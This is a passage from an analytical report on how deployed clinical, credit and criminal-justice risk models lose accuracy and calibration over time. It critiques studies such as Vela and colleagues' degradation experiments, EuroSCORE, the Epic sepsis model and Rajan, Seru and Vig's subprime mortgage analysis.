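F(ℓ) makes the decline appear to speed up, from 2.4 points in the first year to 7 in the third, although the grid has a constant loss of 3 points a year. This happens because the averages for longer lags use fewer and later test years, and the longest lag uses only 2025, the hardest year. The last column avoids the problem by comparing each model with a new one on the same cases before averaging.

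Xiong, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer*, use a version of that comparison for the AUROC. They divide the loss by the new model's lead over chance:

A(Δ) = mean over t of (AUC_t − AUC_(t−Δ)) / (AUC_t − 0.5)

Here AUC_t is the AUC of a model trained in test year t, and AUC_(t−Δ) is that of a model trained Δ years earlier and tested on the same year. One study used hospital records from 2005 to 2021 to test five methods of building models that predict suicide attempts. Models eight years old had lost between 5% and 18% of their advantage over chance, depending on the method. The method with the smallest loss also had the lowest AUC when new, so a slow decline alone is not a reason to choose a model.

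Testing two models on the same cases also reduces noise, because similar models are mostly right about the same cases. With 1,000 cases a year and an accuracy of about 80%, the difference between one model's accuracy in two different years has a margin of error of about 3.5 points. If two models are tested on the same 1,000 cases, and one is right and the other wrong on 10% of them, the difference between their accuracies has a margin of error of about 2 points.

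Few auditors can retrain an operator's model for every past year, but comparing it with one regularly updated model may be enough. *Temporal Generalization* (2025) compares a model trained once, in January 2012, with one updated every month, and treats the widening gap between them as the decay. A bank's auditor could compare the bank's model with a plain logistic regression refitted each year. The two models would differ in accuracy from the start, so the auditor should measure the change in the gap rather than its size.

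All of these formulas measure ranking or classification. For calibration, an auditor can follow the frozen model without a grid, because the ideal O/E ratio is 1 in every period, no matter how hard that period's cases are to rank.

### The claim that 91% of models degrade

The best-known figure on this subject comes from Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*. They used 32 datasets, each with several years of records, covering temperature and humidity in Basel, patient delays at four outpatient facilities, flight delays at 15 American airports, and the prices of 11 shares. They trained four standard types of model on each dataset, which gave 128 pairs of model and dataset. The types were a penalised linear regression, a neural network, and two that combine many decision trees (a random forest and a gradient-boosted model).

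For each pair they simulated 20,000 deployments. Every simulation picked a random date t₀, trained the model on the year of data before it, and tested the model on data from a random number of days later, dT. The result was a relative error:

E_rel(dT) = MSE(t₀ + dT) / MSE(t₀)

Mean squared error (MSE) is the average squared difference between prediction and outcome. A relative error of 1 means that the MSE has not changed, and 2 means that it has doubled. Vela and colleagues included only model-dataset pairs that predicted well at the start, with an R² (the share of variation in the outcome that a model explains) between 0.7 and 0.9. They also excluded datasets with abrupt changes, because they wanted to know whether models fail even when users would see nothing alarming in the data. They observed degradation in 91% of the pairs.

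Others have since applied the figure well beyond these experiments. NannyML makes monitoring software, and its post *91% of ML Models Degrade in Time* (2023) presents the figure as support for tools like its own. Towards Data Science's *91% of ML Models Degrade in Time* reports that the study showed this for "ML models" in general. Xiong and colleagues cite the study, along with one other, for the claim that most clinical AI models become substantially less effective within years of deployment. But the closest model to a clinical one in the study predicted how long patients would wait for an examination.

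All 128 pairs were simulations on old data, not deployed risk models. They predicted quantities such as minutes of delay or the next day's share price, so they have no AUROC or O/E ratio to compare with those of a mortality score. The sample is also less varied than its size suggests, because 26 of the 32 datasets cover airports or shares, and airports in the same country are affected by the same airlines and storms.

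A bigger problem is that the 91% figure counts every pair that got worse by any amount, about 116 in all. A pair whose error rose by a few per cent could count the same as one whose error multiplied by ten, so the figure doesn't measure a rate.

The relative error also mixes the effect of a model's age with the difficulty of the later data, because it divides by the model's own error at training and not by the error of a new model at the later date. Random start dates average out some of this, but older models are still tested on later data on average. Suppose a share price doubles over several years, and a freshly trained model is always off by about 2%. Its typical error in dollars doubles, so its mean squared error quadruples. An old model that was also off by 2% would then have a relative error of 4, even though it predicts as well as a new one. A random forest has a further problem with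 share prices. It averages outcomes from its training data, so it can't predict a price above the highest one there and is bound to fail when a share keeps rising. This problem doesn't arise when the outcome has only two possible values, such as whether a patient will die.

The study is reasonable evidence that models of this kind commonly lose accuracy as they age, even on smooth data. It does not estimate how likely a hospital's or lender's model is to lose accuracy, or how fast that would happen.

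### Shapes of decline

Vela and colleagues' charts of individual pairs are more useful to an auditor than the headline figure. In some, error grew gradually, at most linearly, or hardly at all for several years. In others, it stayed low for a year or more and then rose sharply. An auditor who measured the slope during that first year would predict many more years of low error.

In a third group, the typical error stayed fairly low but the spread widened, and the worst quarter of the simulated deployments became much worse than the best. An average over many sites could hide this spread, which matters to a hospital because it runs only one deployment.

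Error can also fall again. In some of the airport and patient charts, it rose and fell on a yearly cycle, although the raw data showed no obvious seasons. The cycle was stronger, with higher peaks, for a neural network trained on three months of weather data than for one trained on a full year. A test in July and another in January could therefore make a seasonal change look like a lasting trend. *Counteracting Concept Drift by Learning with Future Malware Predictions* (2024) describes a faster reversal. Detectors trained in July and early August caught only 60% to 75% of malicious software in October test weeks, when newer ones caught over 95%. By the end of November, even old detectors caught more than 80%.

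A frozen model gives the same output for the same input, so its error can change only if the cases or their outcomes change. Vela and colleagues go too far when they conclude that ageing is separate from drift in the data and that its true causes lie in the models. But their results show that models differ greatly in how much accuracy they lose from a given change. On the same weather data, a neural network became inaccurate after a good first year, while a linear regression stayed accurate. Even the settings and the random numbers used in training could alter the pattern. The visible amount of change in the data is therefore a poor guide to how much accuracy a particular model will lose.

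Rates vary just as widely between tasks. In *Drift Happens*, the models lost between 7 and 14 points of accuracy on later portraits, but most lost only about 3 points of AUROC when sorting scientific papers by subject over about 25 years. *LAVA* (2024) describes a model that predicts how long virtual machines in a data centre will run. Its accuracy was stable for several months after deployment, but the model needed retraining about once a month to keep its accuracy high. A rate measured on another model is little use for setting a schedule unless that model is similar and does a similar job.

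Vela and colleagues also propose measuring the probability that a model of a given age still has less than double its original squared error, which doesn't require assuming that error changes with age in any particular shape. Doubling is an arbitrary limit. If the outcomes varied as much as before, it would lower a model's R² from 0.9 to 0.8, or from 0.7 to 0.4. An auditor could instead set a limit based on the harm that errors do, and find the age at which the chance of staying within it becomes too low. In the two datasets for which they plotted this probability, it fell faster with age for some models than for others, and it was not always high even soon after training.

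## Clinical models: measured change after deployment

Hospitals record which patients survive, so researchers can follow a clinical risk model for ten years or more. They can replay the model on old records, as Vela and colleagues did with flights and share prices, or do a live study, which collects the predictions that the hospital's own system produced at the time. Live studies are rarer but more informative, because a patient's record is usually more complete a month later than when the model ran. If a laboratory slows down, for example, a live model has to predict without the latest blood test. A replay on the finished record includes that test, so it doesn't show the effect of the delay.

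### EuroSCORE and its growing overestimate

EuroSCORE estimates a patient's chance of dying in hospital after cardiac surgery. Van Calster and colleagues summarise a study of the score in 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. Surgeons were using the score during those years, but the study tested it retrospectively on surgical records.

| | Start of the period | End of the period |
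|---|---|---|
| Observed death rate | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Average predicted risk | 5.6% | 7.6% |
| O/E ratio | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Predicted deaths per actual death | 1.37 | 2.71 |

The last row almost doubled in ten years, which gives a yearly growth factor of

((7.6 / 2.8) / (5.6 / 4.1))^(1/10) ≈ 1.07

The overprediction therefore grew by about 7% a year. At that rate, a score that was perfectly calibrated at launch would overestimate deaths by 20% in less than three years. EuroSCORE itself already predicted 37% too many deaths in the first year of the data. Its AUROC varied between 0.79 and 0.85 over the period, with no systematic decline.

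The death rate fell by about a third while the average prediction rose by about a third, and either change alone would have taken the O/E ratio from 0.73 to roughly 0.5. The average prediction rose because patients were older on average and more of them had recently had a heart attack. The researchers suggested that surgeons had become more willing to operate on such patients because anaesthesia, surgery and aftercare had improved. If so, better care made the score's predictions too high and also led surgeons to operate on more patients with a high predicted risk of death.

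Someone monitoring only the death rate would have seen it improve. Hospitals also use these scores to compare their results with those of other hospitals, and an outdated score that predicts too many deaths makes nearly every hospital look good. By 2011, a hospital with typical patients and twice the national death rate would have had an O/E ratio of 0.74, so it could have reported fewer deaths than expected.

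A successor, EuroSCORE II, appeared in 2012, based on operations from twelve weeks in 2010. In *Is EuroSCORE II still a reliable predictor for cardiac surgery mortality*, Mastroiacovo, Bonomi and colleagues (2023) tested it on 4,034 patients at one Milan hospital between 2016 and 2022. The AUROC was 0.834, but the score overestimated deaths among low-risk patients having planned surgery and greatly underestimated them among emergency patients with a predicted risk above 10%. These errors would partly cancel out in an overall O/E ratio. A change in the mix of operations could plausibly have caused them, since simple bypass operations made up 47% of the cases used to develop the score but only 17% of those in Milan. However, the study analyses the whole period together, so it gives no rate of change, and a specialist centre in Milan may already have differed from the average European hospital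 in 2010.

### Whether some types of model last longer

Most comparisons of model types come from replays, because researchers can build several models on the same old data and test them all on later data. Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) did this for US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*. They built models on 2003 admissions to predict kidney injury during a hospital stay, using methods that included logistic regression, random forests and neural networks, and tested them on admissions up to 2012. The AUROC stayed near 0.75, but every model increasingly overestimated risk.

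The share of patients with kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2% over those nine years. If a model's average prediction had stayed at 7.7%, its O/E ratio would have dropped to 0.81, and its overprediction would have grown by about 2.4% a year. Overprediction probably grew faster than that, because the patients became older and more of them had a history of cancer or diabetes, which would tend to raise predictions.

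A companion study, *Calibration Drift Among Regression and Machine Learning Models for Hospital Mortality* (2018), used seven methods to predict death within 30 days of admission. The models were trained on 2006 admissions to veterans' hospitals and tested on admissions from 2007 to 2013. Discrimination remained stable for all seven methods, but calibration declined for all except the neural network.

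Davis's 2017 thesis, *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, concludes that regressions need more frequent checks than machine-learning models. Random forests and neural networks drifted less than regressions for both outcomes. One likely reason is that a plain regression assumes that each predictor's effect has a simple shape. The fit may be good for typical patients and poor for unusual ones, so errors grow when unusual patients become common. However, for mortality, a logistic regression with an L2 penalty, which pulls the weights towards zero, drifted about as little as the random forest, and this weakens the thesis's conclusion. A hospital might therefore get much of the benefit of a machine-learning model from a better-fitted regression.

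*Performance Drift in Machine Learning Models for Cardiac Surgery Risk Prediction* (Dong, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) tested five models trained on British heart operations from 2012 to 2016, along with EuroSCORE II, on 69,891 operations from January 2017 to March 2019. The neural network's AUROC fell fastest, by about 0.017 a year, compared with 0.011 for logistic regression, 0.008 for boosted decision trees, 0.007 for EuroSCORE II and 0.005 for the random forest. Only logistic regression had no statistically significant decline in calibration. Overall performance fell most sharply in late 2017 and mid-2018, at about the same time as sudden shifts in the share of urgent operations.

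These slopes are much less certain than they look. At the study's overall death rate, about 70 patients died in each month of the test period, so the standard error of a monthly AUROC is about 0.03. A slope fitted to 27 such months has a margin of error of about 0.017 a year, which is as large as the steepest decline in the study. Dong and colleagues nevertheless report that every model's AUROC fell with a p-value below 0.0001. For their overall performance measure, they drew 1,000 resamples of the same patients and computed confidence intervals as if each resample were a separate measurement. The p-values for the slopes probably have the same fault.

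Their calibration result for EuroSCORE II also can't apply to the score as surgeons use it. They report an average calibration error of 0.36, but the score's average prediction was about 3% and fewer than 3% of patients died, so the error could not have exceeded about 0.06.

The veterans' studies are larger and longer, so they deserve more weight on calibration, but they cover one health system and two outcomes. An auditor has no good reason to audit one hospital's neural network less often than another hospital's regression model just because it is a neural network.

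### What live systems add

*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) provides the most detailed live evidence. It followed four AI systems at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months after launch, during which nobody changed the models, their inputs or their thresholds. System A predicts whether a ward patient will need intensive care within 24 hours, and System B predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. System C supports diagnosis in outpatient clinics, and System D uses CT and MRI scans to predict a bad outcome within 30 days. Each system made between 68,000 and 1.24 million predictions.

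| System | AUROC at validation | AUROC, first six months | AUROC, afterwards | Slope at validation | Slope, first six months | Slope, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| C | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| D | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

A calibration slope near 0.7 is a serious fault. Suppose System A's predictions are still accurate for patients it gives a 10% risk. Patients it gives a 40% risk then have a true risk of about 28%, and those it gives a 2% risk have a true risk of about 3%. During the first six months, the AUROC of Systems A and B fell by only 0.01. System D's slope held up best of the four, but its AUROC fell most.

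Unlike the EuroSCORE and veterans' studies, this study found a clear loss of ranking ability within two years. This may be partly because the systems were live. The share of missing inputs rose over time, especially in Systems A and B, where recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and unfinished nursing notes were more often unavailable when the model ran. In all four systems, the calibration slope was lower when more inputs were missing, but it had almost no relation to changes in patient demographics. The correlation with missing inputs covers at most 24 months per system, and anything else that changed steadily over that time could have produced it.

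Some of the loss was probably present at launch. Kopanitsa also compared validation with the first three and the first nine months after launch. The average slope was below its validation level by 0.08 over the first three months, 0.11 over the first six and 0.14 over the first nine. Plotted at the middle of each period, these differences lie on a line that starts about 0.05 below the validation level at launch and drops by 0.02 a month. The initial gap looks like the difference between tidy validation data and live data, and only the later fall looks like drift. Comparing the first six months with the later period therefore gives a better yearly rate than starting from validation. The midpoints of those two periods are 9 to 12 months apart, so the slope fell by roughly 0.17 to 0.23 a year in Systems A and B, and by 0.06 to 0.11 in Systems C and D.

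The study has one author and covers one organisation. Its systems are anonymous, so outsiders can't check the figures against a known product. Kopanitsa also excluded any system that staff had retrained or whose threshold they had changed. This keeps those changes from affecting the comparison, but it may over-represent neglected models. System A predicts transfer to intensive care, which depends partly on decisions by staff who can see its score. The results show that a live system can lose calibration within months, but they are weak evidence about how often that happens.

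### Sudden changes

At Vanderbilt University Medical Center, a model called VSAIL estimates the risk that a patient will think about or attempt suicide in the next 30 days. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (Davis, Walsh and Matheny, 2022) examined the model's stored predictions from live use between December 2019 and January 2022. It tracked the number needed to screen, which is how many flagged patients staff must assess to find one who has the outcome. The monthly median was 19 in the first year, but the number jumped in February 2021, and the median from then on was 136.

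The number needed to screen rose because the hospital had begun to apply VSAIL to a much broader group of patients. Among the kind of patients the model had covered before, the median was 22. The number needed to screen is the inverse of precision, so a lower rate of suicidal behaviour in the new group would be enough to raise it. An auditor who saw only the monthly totals would have found a sevenfold deterioration and might have ordered a new model. The higher number still matters to the clinics, because their staff have to do the extra assessments.

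A much larger example comes from the Veterans Health Administration, whose Care Assessment Needs (CAN) score predicts whether a patient will be admitted to hospital or die within 90 days. The agency trained one version on 2016 data and launched it in January 2019. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) retrospectively recalculated that version's scores for more than five million veterans each December. An O/E ratio for each year can be calculated from the paper's averages. The last column shows how many of the patients in the top tenth of scores had the outcome.

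| Scores from December | Average predicted risk | Observed outcomes | O/E ratio | Top tenth with the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3.7% | 3.76% | 1.02 | 18.3% |
| 2017 | 3.8% | 3.88% | 1.02 | 18.7% |
| 2018 | 3.9% | 3.89% | 1.00 | 18.4% |
| 2019 | 3.9% | 3.13% | 0.80 | 15.7% |
| 2020 | 3.7% | 2.97% | 0.80 | 14.3% |

The O/E ratio stayed close to 1 for three years, then fell by a fifth in one year and remained at the lower level. No year had the loss of about 6 or 7% that a straight line through the five points would suggest. The model's ranking hardly changed. The AUROC was stable, and the success rate in the top tenth fell by 22% between 2016 and 2020, about as much as outcomes in the whole population, which fell by 21%. Kolla and colleagues calculate that the drift produced 18,288 additional false positives.

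They link the change mainly to the COVID-19 pandemic, but the timing only partly fits. The 90 days after the December 2019 scores ended in March 2020, so the pandemic could have affected only the last few weeks. If it affected three of the thirteen weeks, admissions and deaths would have had to fall by about 85% in those weeks to produce the whole drop. Something else probably contributed, perhaps a change in how the agency delivered or recorded care. The pandemic better explains the later changes, including the large shifts in clinic visits, telehealth and laboratory tests between 2019 and 2020.

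The pandemic's effect on sepsis alerts was faster and easier to see. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted live alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model, made by the hospitals' health-record software vendor. Three weeks before each health system's first COVID-19 case, the model flagged 9% of patients on an average day (953 of 10,159). Three weeks after it, the model flagged 21% (1,363 of 6,634).

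Some of that rise occurred because the hospitals had fewer patients, having cancelled planned operations and kept their sickest patients. If the number of alerts had stayed at 953, the share of patients with an alert would still have risen to 14%. But the number of alerts also grew by 43%, and nurses had to respond to them during an emergency. The University of Michigan switched the alerts off in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, because nurses complained.

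Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so their figures don't show whether the model's predictions got worse. Many of the extra patients may really have been in danger. The hospital still had good reason to act, because its sepsis procedures assumed a bacterial infection and its staff couldn't keep up. A change in workload can make a model unusable before anyone knows whether its accuracy has changed.

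### The Epic sepsis model's poor results elsewhere

The Epic Sepsis Model is also well known for doing badly in independent tests, but those results do not necessarily show decay. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, external evaluations of version 1 produced AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* similarly found that real-world AUROCs for several of Epic's models were lower and more variable than Epic's own figures.

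None of this shows that the model got worse over time. The company's figures and the independent ones come from different hospitals, and are often based on different definitions of sepsis or rules about which predictions count. Nobody had measured the model's earlier performance at the same hospital in the same way, so it may have done just as badly there from the start. If so, that is arguably worse for the hospital than drift, because a local test before launch would have revealed the problem.

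Epic released version 2 of the model in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that version 1 was a regression with the same fixed weights everywhere. Version 2 combines many decision trees and is trained on each hospital's own records, using a newer definition of sepsis. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in February 2026, covers 227,091 hospital stays in four large US health systems. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, much better than version 1's reputation would suggest. The study still found large differences between institutions and a high number of alerts, with a low share of them correct. In the patient-level evaluation mentioned above, which seems to cover version 2, staff received about six false alerts for each true one.

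The higher AUROC isn't evidence of recovery over time either, because version 2 is a different model with a different target. Version 2 is also trained locally, so two hospitals using it are running different models. Each will degrade at its own rate from the date its hospital last trained it, so an auditor needs that date as well as the version number.

### Models that changed little

Vanderbilt also runs LACE+, a Canadian formula that predicts readmission within 30 days of discharge. The hospital calibrated it to local patients. Davis and colleagues found no significant trend in its live O/E ratio over the first two and a half years from January 2018, although the monthly values varied a good deal. The ratio may have started to fall in the last year, which ended in March 2022. The formula may have begun to overestimate risk, or the hospital may have become better at preventing readmissions.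 Some patients may also have been readmitted to other hospitals, and the study's data didn't include those readmissions.

In *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024) built separate models for delirium, sepsis and kidney injury at two German hospitals, then tested them on data from later years. The tests covered 2018 to 2021 at a community hospital and 2019 to 2021 at a heart and diabetes centre. No model's AUROC changed significantly between any two years. Calibration shifted for some of the delirium and sepsis models, but the net benefit of acting on the predictions did not decline significantly.

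The alert figures were less reassuring at the community hospital, where the share of patients with a sepsis alert rose from 11.9% in 2018 to 17.2% in 2021, while the share with sepsis stayed at 1.7%. That is an increase from about seven patients with an alert for each patient with sepsis to about ten. The rise began before the pandemic, and the researchers think it reflects longer patient records, which contain more data that could trigger an alert. At the heart centre, the alert rate stayed at about 13%.

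The study also evaluated each model at the end of the patient's stay, when the record is fullest and prediction is easiest, so it might have missed a decline in the early predictions, which are the ones doctors could act on. Several of the authors work for Dedalus, which sells hospital software, and they built the models. "No deterioration" is too generous a description of a system whose alerts increased by almost half for the same number of cases, although none of this makes the stable AUROCs wrong.

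The next table puts the results on a yearly scale where the published figures allow it. Clinical models rarely lost much ranking ability in a year, except in Kopanitsa's live systems, and changes in calibration ranged from no clear trend to a 20% fall in one year. The table can't show what share of clinical models drift, because these models are not a random sample. Researchers choose models with good records, and a striking decline is easier to publish than stable performance.

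| Model and period | Type of study | Change in AUROC per year | Other change per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSCORE, 2001–2011 | Replay of a deployed score | No clear trend | Overprediction up about 7% |
| Veterans' kidney-injury models, 2003–2012 | Replay | Little change | Overprediction up, probably by more than 2% |
| Veterans' mortality models, 2006–2013 | Replay | Little change | Worse calibration in six of seven methods |
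| UK cardiac-surgery models, 2017–2019 | Replay | −0.005 to −0.017, with a margin of error of about 0.017 | Small declines in calibration |
| Kopanitsa's Systems A and B, first 18–24 months | Live | −0.03 to −0.05 | Calibration slope down 0.17 to 0.23 |
| Kopanitsa's System C, first 18–24 months | Live | About −0.01 | Calibration slope down 0.08 to 0.11 |
| Kopanitsa's System D, first 18–24 months | Live | −0.04 to −0.05 | Calibration slope down 0.06 to 0.08 |
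| Veterans' CAN score, 2016–2018 | Replay of a deployed score | Little change | O/E ratio down about 1% |
| Veterans' CAN score, 2018–2019 | Replay of a deployed score | Little change | O/E ratio down 20% |
| Vanderbilt's VSAIL, original type of patient, 2019–2022 | Live | Not reported | Number needed to screen stable at about 20 |
| Vanderbilt's LACE+, 2018–2022 | Live | Not reported | No clear trend in the O/E ratio until a possible fall in the last year |
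| German community hospital, 2018–2021 | Replay | −0.005 to +0.001 | Share of patients with a sepsis alert up 13% |
| German heart centre, 2019–2021 | Replay | −0.005 to +0.005 | Share of patients with a sepsis alert unchanged |

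## Credit and criminal-justice scores: measured change over time

Lenders and courts usually wait longer for outcomes than hospitals do, and they never see outcomes for some of the people they score. Drift is therefore harder to measure in credit and criminal-justice scores than in clinical ones, and errors can grow for longer before anyone sees them.

### How a credit scorecard works

Lenders call their risk models scorecards. To build one, an analyst takes past customers and labels each of them good or bad. By the convention that Sousa, Gama and Brandão, in *The roles of short-term and long-term memory in credit scoring*, describe, a bad customer is one who falls more than 90 days behind on payments within 12 months. The analyst then fits a model, often a logistic regression, that turns each applicant's details into a score:

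s = ln( P(good) / P(bad) )

The score is the linear predictor of a default model with its sign reversed, so a higher score means a safer customer. A score of 3 corresponds to about 20 good customers for each bad one, or a default risk of 4.7%. Lenders usually convert it to a more convenient scale, such as the 300 to 850 range of the FICO score, the standard US credit score. They accept only applicants who score above a threshold.

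Hand (2004), in *Good practice in retail credit scorecard assessment*, remarks that every scorecard is out of date as soon as a lender starts to use it, because the outcomes used to build it took time to appear. According to Sousa and colleagues, the development sample often covers two or more years, and building and installing the scorecard takes another 9 to 18 months, so the data are at best about three years old on the first day of use. The lender then waits 12 more months for its first new borrowers to repay or default, so the development data are about four years old by the time it can fully compare predicted and observed defaults.

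Partial results arrive sooner, but they undercount defaults. A default counts as soon as it happens, whereas a borrower who has paid so far can still default at any time until the loan ends. If a lender compares defaults from the first six months after launch with a 12-month prediction, the scorecard will appear to overestimate risk. The fair comparison is with the number of defaults expected by month six, which the lender can calculate only if it knows how quickly earlier borrowers defaulted.

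### The applicants a lender turned away

A lender's records show how often accepted applicants with a given score default. That rate depends on both the borrowers and how the lender chose them. Analysts use methods called reject inference to estimate how rejected applicants would have behaved, but these methods require assumptions because nobody observed those applicants' outcomes. The lender can observe real outcomes by accepting a small random sample of applicants below the score threshold, though this leads to some extra defaults.

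Hand uses an invented example to show how misleading the records of accepted applicants can be. One applicant in ten is bad, and the threshold stays fixed. Later, the bad applicants' scores cluster more tightly, with an average a little below the threshold. The last row of the table follows from the score distributions that Hand assumed, but a real lender couldn't calculate it.

| | At launch | Later |
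|---|---|---|
| Share of accepted applicants who turn out bad | 4.7% | 5.3% |
| Gini coefficient, accepted applicants only | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| Gini coefficient, all applicants | 0.52 | 0.47 |

The scorecard has become worse at separating good applicants from bad, yet the only Gini coefficient the lender can see, the one for accepted applicants, has almost doubled. The bad applicants who are still accepted now score just above the threshold. This puts them near the bottom of the accepted group, so the ranking within that group looks excellent even though the lender has accepted them.

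Hand concludes that lenders should judge such a scorecard by the bad rate among accepted applicants. This makes sense if the only decision is whether to accept, as he assumes. A lender that also uses the score to set interest rates or credit limits still needs it to rank accepted applicants well. The bad rate also rises in a recession, even if the scorecard ranks people as well as before.

Something similar happened with a real scorecard. *A statistical technique to enhance application scorecard monitoring* reports a Gini coefficient of 36% (AUROC 0.68) for accepted applicants at development and 48% (AUROC 0.74) after the lender put the scorecard into use. The scorecard was frozen, and most of the 12-point rise came from comparing different groups of people. The accepted applicants in the development data had probably passed an older set of rules. On a comparable basis, the development figure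 was 45%, which leaves a rise of only three points. An auditor who used 36% as the baseline could have missed a real loss of up to nine points, because even a fall from 45% to 36% would have looked like no change.

### Slow change in ordinary times

Hand writes that scorecards gradually lose predictive power, and that lenders monitor them to decide when to build a replacement. He offers this as background and does not measure the rate. Sousa and colleagues also expect static scorecards to degrade, but one of their earlier results suggests that this depends on the portfolio. In 2013 they won a competition to design a credit model that could cope with several years of gradual market change. The longest training period they tried produced the best model in the long run. If the relationship between borrowers' details and default had been changing fast, the older data should have made the model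 worse. They concluded that some portfolios are quite stable and that a static model may suit these portfolios while conditions stay calm.

FICO, the company behind the credit score, says that borrowers with a score of 760 repay more reliably than those with 700, and that this order holds across economic cycles. But the odds of repayment at any particular score change over time. FICO measures these odds as the number of satisfactory payers for each customer who falls at least 90 days behind within 12 months. On existing credit cards, the odds peaked in the first years of the COVID-19 pandemic, when government payments and lenders' leniency kept defaults historically low. They have since moved back towards their earlier level.

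FICO sells the score, and its evidence for stable ranking is that the odds of repayment still rise steeply with the score, which is less precise than a yearly Gini coefficient. The shift in level is easier to accept, since reporting it doesn't help FICO sell the score. Suppose the odds at some score fell from 40 to 1 to 25 to 1. The default rate would rise from 2.4% to 3.8%, and a lender still using the old conversion would have an O/E ratio of about 1.6 at that score. FICO says it never designed the score to give a fixed estimate of risk, so each lender has to convert scores into probabilities. An auditor should therefore ask when the lender last updated its conversion and which version of the score it buys. A lender that had calibrated to 2019 might have seen its predictions become inaccurate and then largely recover without recalibration, while one that recalibrated to 2021 would have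 started to underestimate defaults.

Change may be faster in digital lending, where companies make small, short loans online. *PDx* (Amed, Chan and Banerjee, 2025) tested several types of model on peer-to-peer, business and car loans. Models that combine many decision trees were the most accurate but needed frequent updates. Logistic regressions and neural networks degraded more, though in the veterans' hospitals neural networks had held up better than plain regressions. The paper promotes a system that compares the current model with retrained alternatives every month, and rapid decay strengthens the case for that system. Only eight of the 36 entries in its table of credit-scoring studies list a test on data from a later period, which helps to explain why good measurements are hard to find.

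### When lenders stopped checking

The clearest account of why a credit model failed concerns American subprime mortgages, which went to people with poor credit records. Lenders increasingly securitised these loans, meaning that they sold them to investors. The share of new subprime loans that they sold in this way rose from about 30% in 1997 to almost 85% in 2006. Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009), in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, argue that this changed what a given credit score meant:

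1. A lender can see an applicant's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house (the loan-to-value ratio). For an extra cost, a loan officer can learn things that are hard to prove to outsiders, such as that the applicant may soon lose their job or that the appraiser overvalued the house.
2. A lender that keeps the loan loses money if the borrower defaults, so these extra checks are worth paying for when the applicant is a doubtful case.
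3. Investors can't verify what the loan officer learned. They pay the same price for two loans that look the same on paper.
4. A lender that expects to sell the loan has little to gain from checking. It stops, and it lends to people it would previously have refused.
5. Borrowers with the same score now default more often, even if the people applying are no different from before.

A hypothetical example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose 100 applicants have the same score, but 80 have a 5% risk of default and 20 have a 50% risk. If loan officers identify and reject 15 of the risky ones, the 85 who get loans have an average risk of 7.6%. If the officers stop screening and all 100 get loans, the average risk is 14%. A model fitted to the earlier loans would have an O/E ratio of 1.8 on the new ones, although neither the applicants nor their scores had changed.

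The lenders themselves caused this concept shift. It also arose because the outcomes of rejected applicants were missing. The early records contained only people who had passed the extra checks, so a model built from them couldn't be used to estimate how risky everyone else with the same score was.

Interest rates showed signs of the change. In 1997 the credit score and loan-to-value ratio explained 3% of the variation in the rates borrowers paid, and by 2006 they explained 50%. Lenders seem to have stopped using most other information. The researchers then fitted a logistic regression to loans from 1997 to 2000 and used it, unchanged, to predict which later borrowers would default within two years. The table adds the average prediction and O/E ratio, calculated from their results, and the date by which an auditor could have had complete outcomes.

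| Year of loan | Predicted defaults | Observed defaults | O/E ratio | Outcomes complete at the end of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 12.0% | 16.0% | 1.33 | 2003 |
| 2002 | 9.4% | 14.1% | 1.50 | 2004 |
| 2003 | 6.9% | 11.9% | 1.73 | 2005 |
| 2004 | 6.1% | 13.9% | 2.27 | 2006 |
| 2005 | 6.4% | 21.1% | 3.28 | 2007 |
| 2006 | 7.7% | 33.2% | 4.31 | 2008 |

The study's records ended in May 2008, so the last row misses some defaults on loans made late in 2006.

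Between the loans of 2001 and those of 2003, the model's predicted default rate fell by more than 40%, partly because average credit scores had risen, while the observed rate fell by only about a quarter. Anyone who tracked only the observed rate would have thought that lending was getting safer. The population stability index, which lenders use to detect changes in the distribution of scores, would at most have shown that borrowers had changed, apparently for the better. The ratio of observed to expected defaults (O/E) rose by about 20% a year up to the loans of 2004. An auditor could have seen a ratio of 1.33 at the start of 2004 and 1.73 at the start of 2006, well before the crisis.

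Falling house prices explain part of the later errors but not the early ones, because national prices did not fall in the two years after any loan made up to 2004. Two further tests support the explanation based on loan officers' checks. In the first, the researchers applied the same method to loans with little documentation of income or assets made in 1999 and 2000, when lenders still kept most subprime loans, and the model's average error was below one percentage point. In the second, they compared later loans with and without full documentation, since unverifiable information matters less when a borrower has proved their income. For loans made in 2006, the model underpredicted defaults by 20 points for those with little documentation and by 10 points for those with full documentation.

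The two kinds of loan were concentrated in much the same areas, so local house prices fell for both groups. The comparison also assumes that both groups were equally sensitive to the fall. People who couldn't or wouldn't document their income may have had less money to fall back on, in which case loan officers don't explain some of the gap. The published version (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2015) also reports that a loan's interest rate became a worse predictor of default as securitisation grew. This fits the idea that rates had once reflected what loan officers knew.

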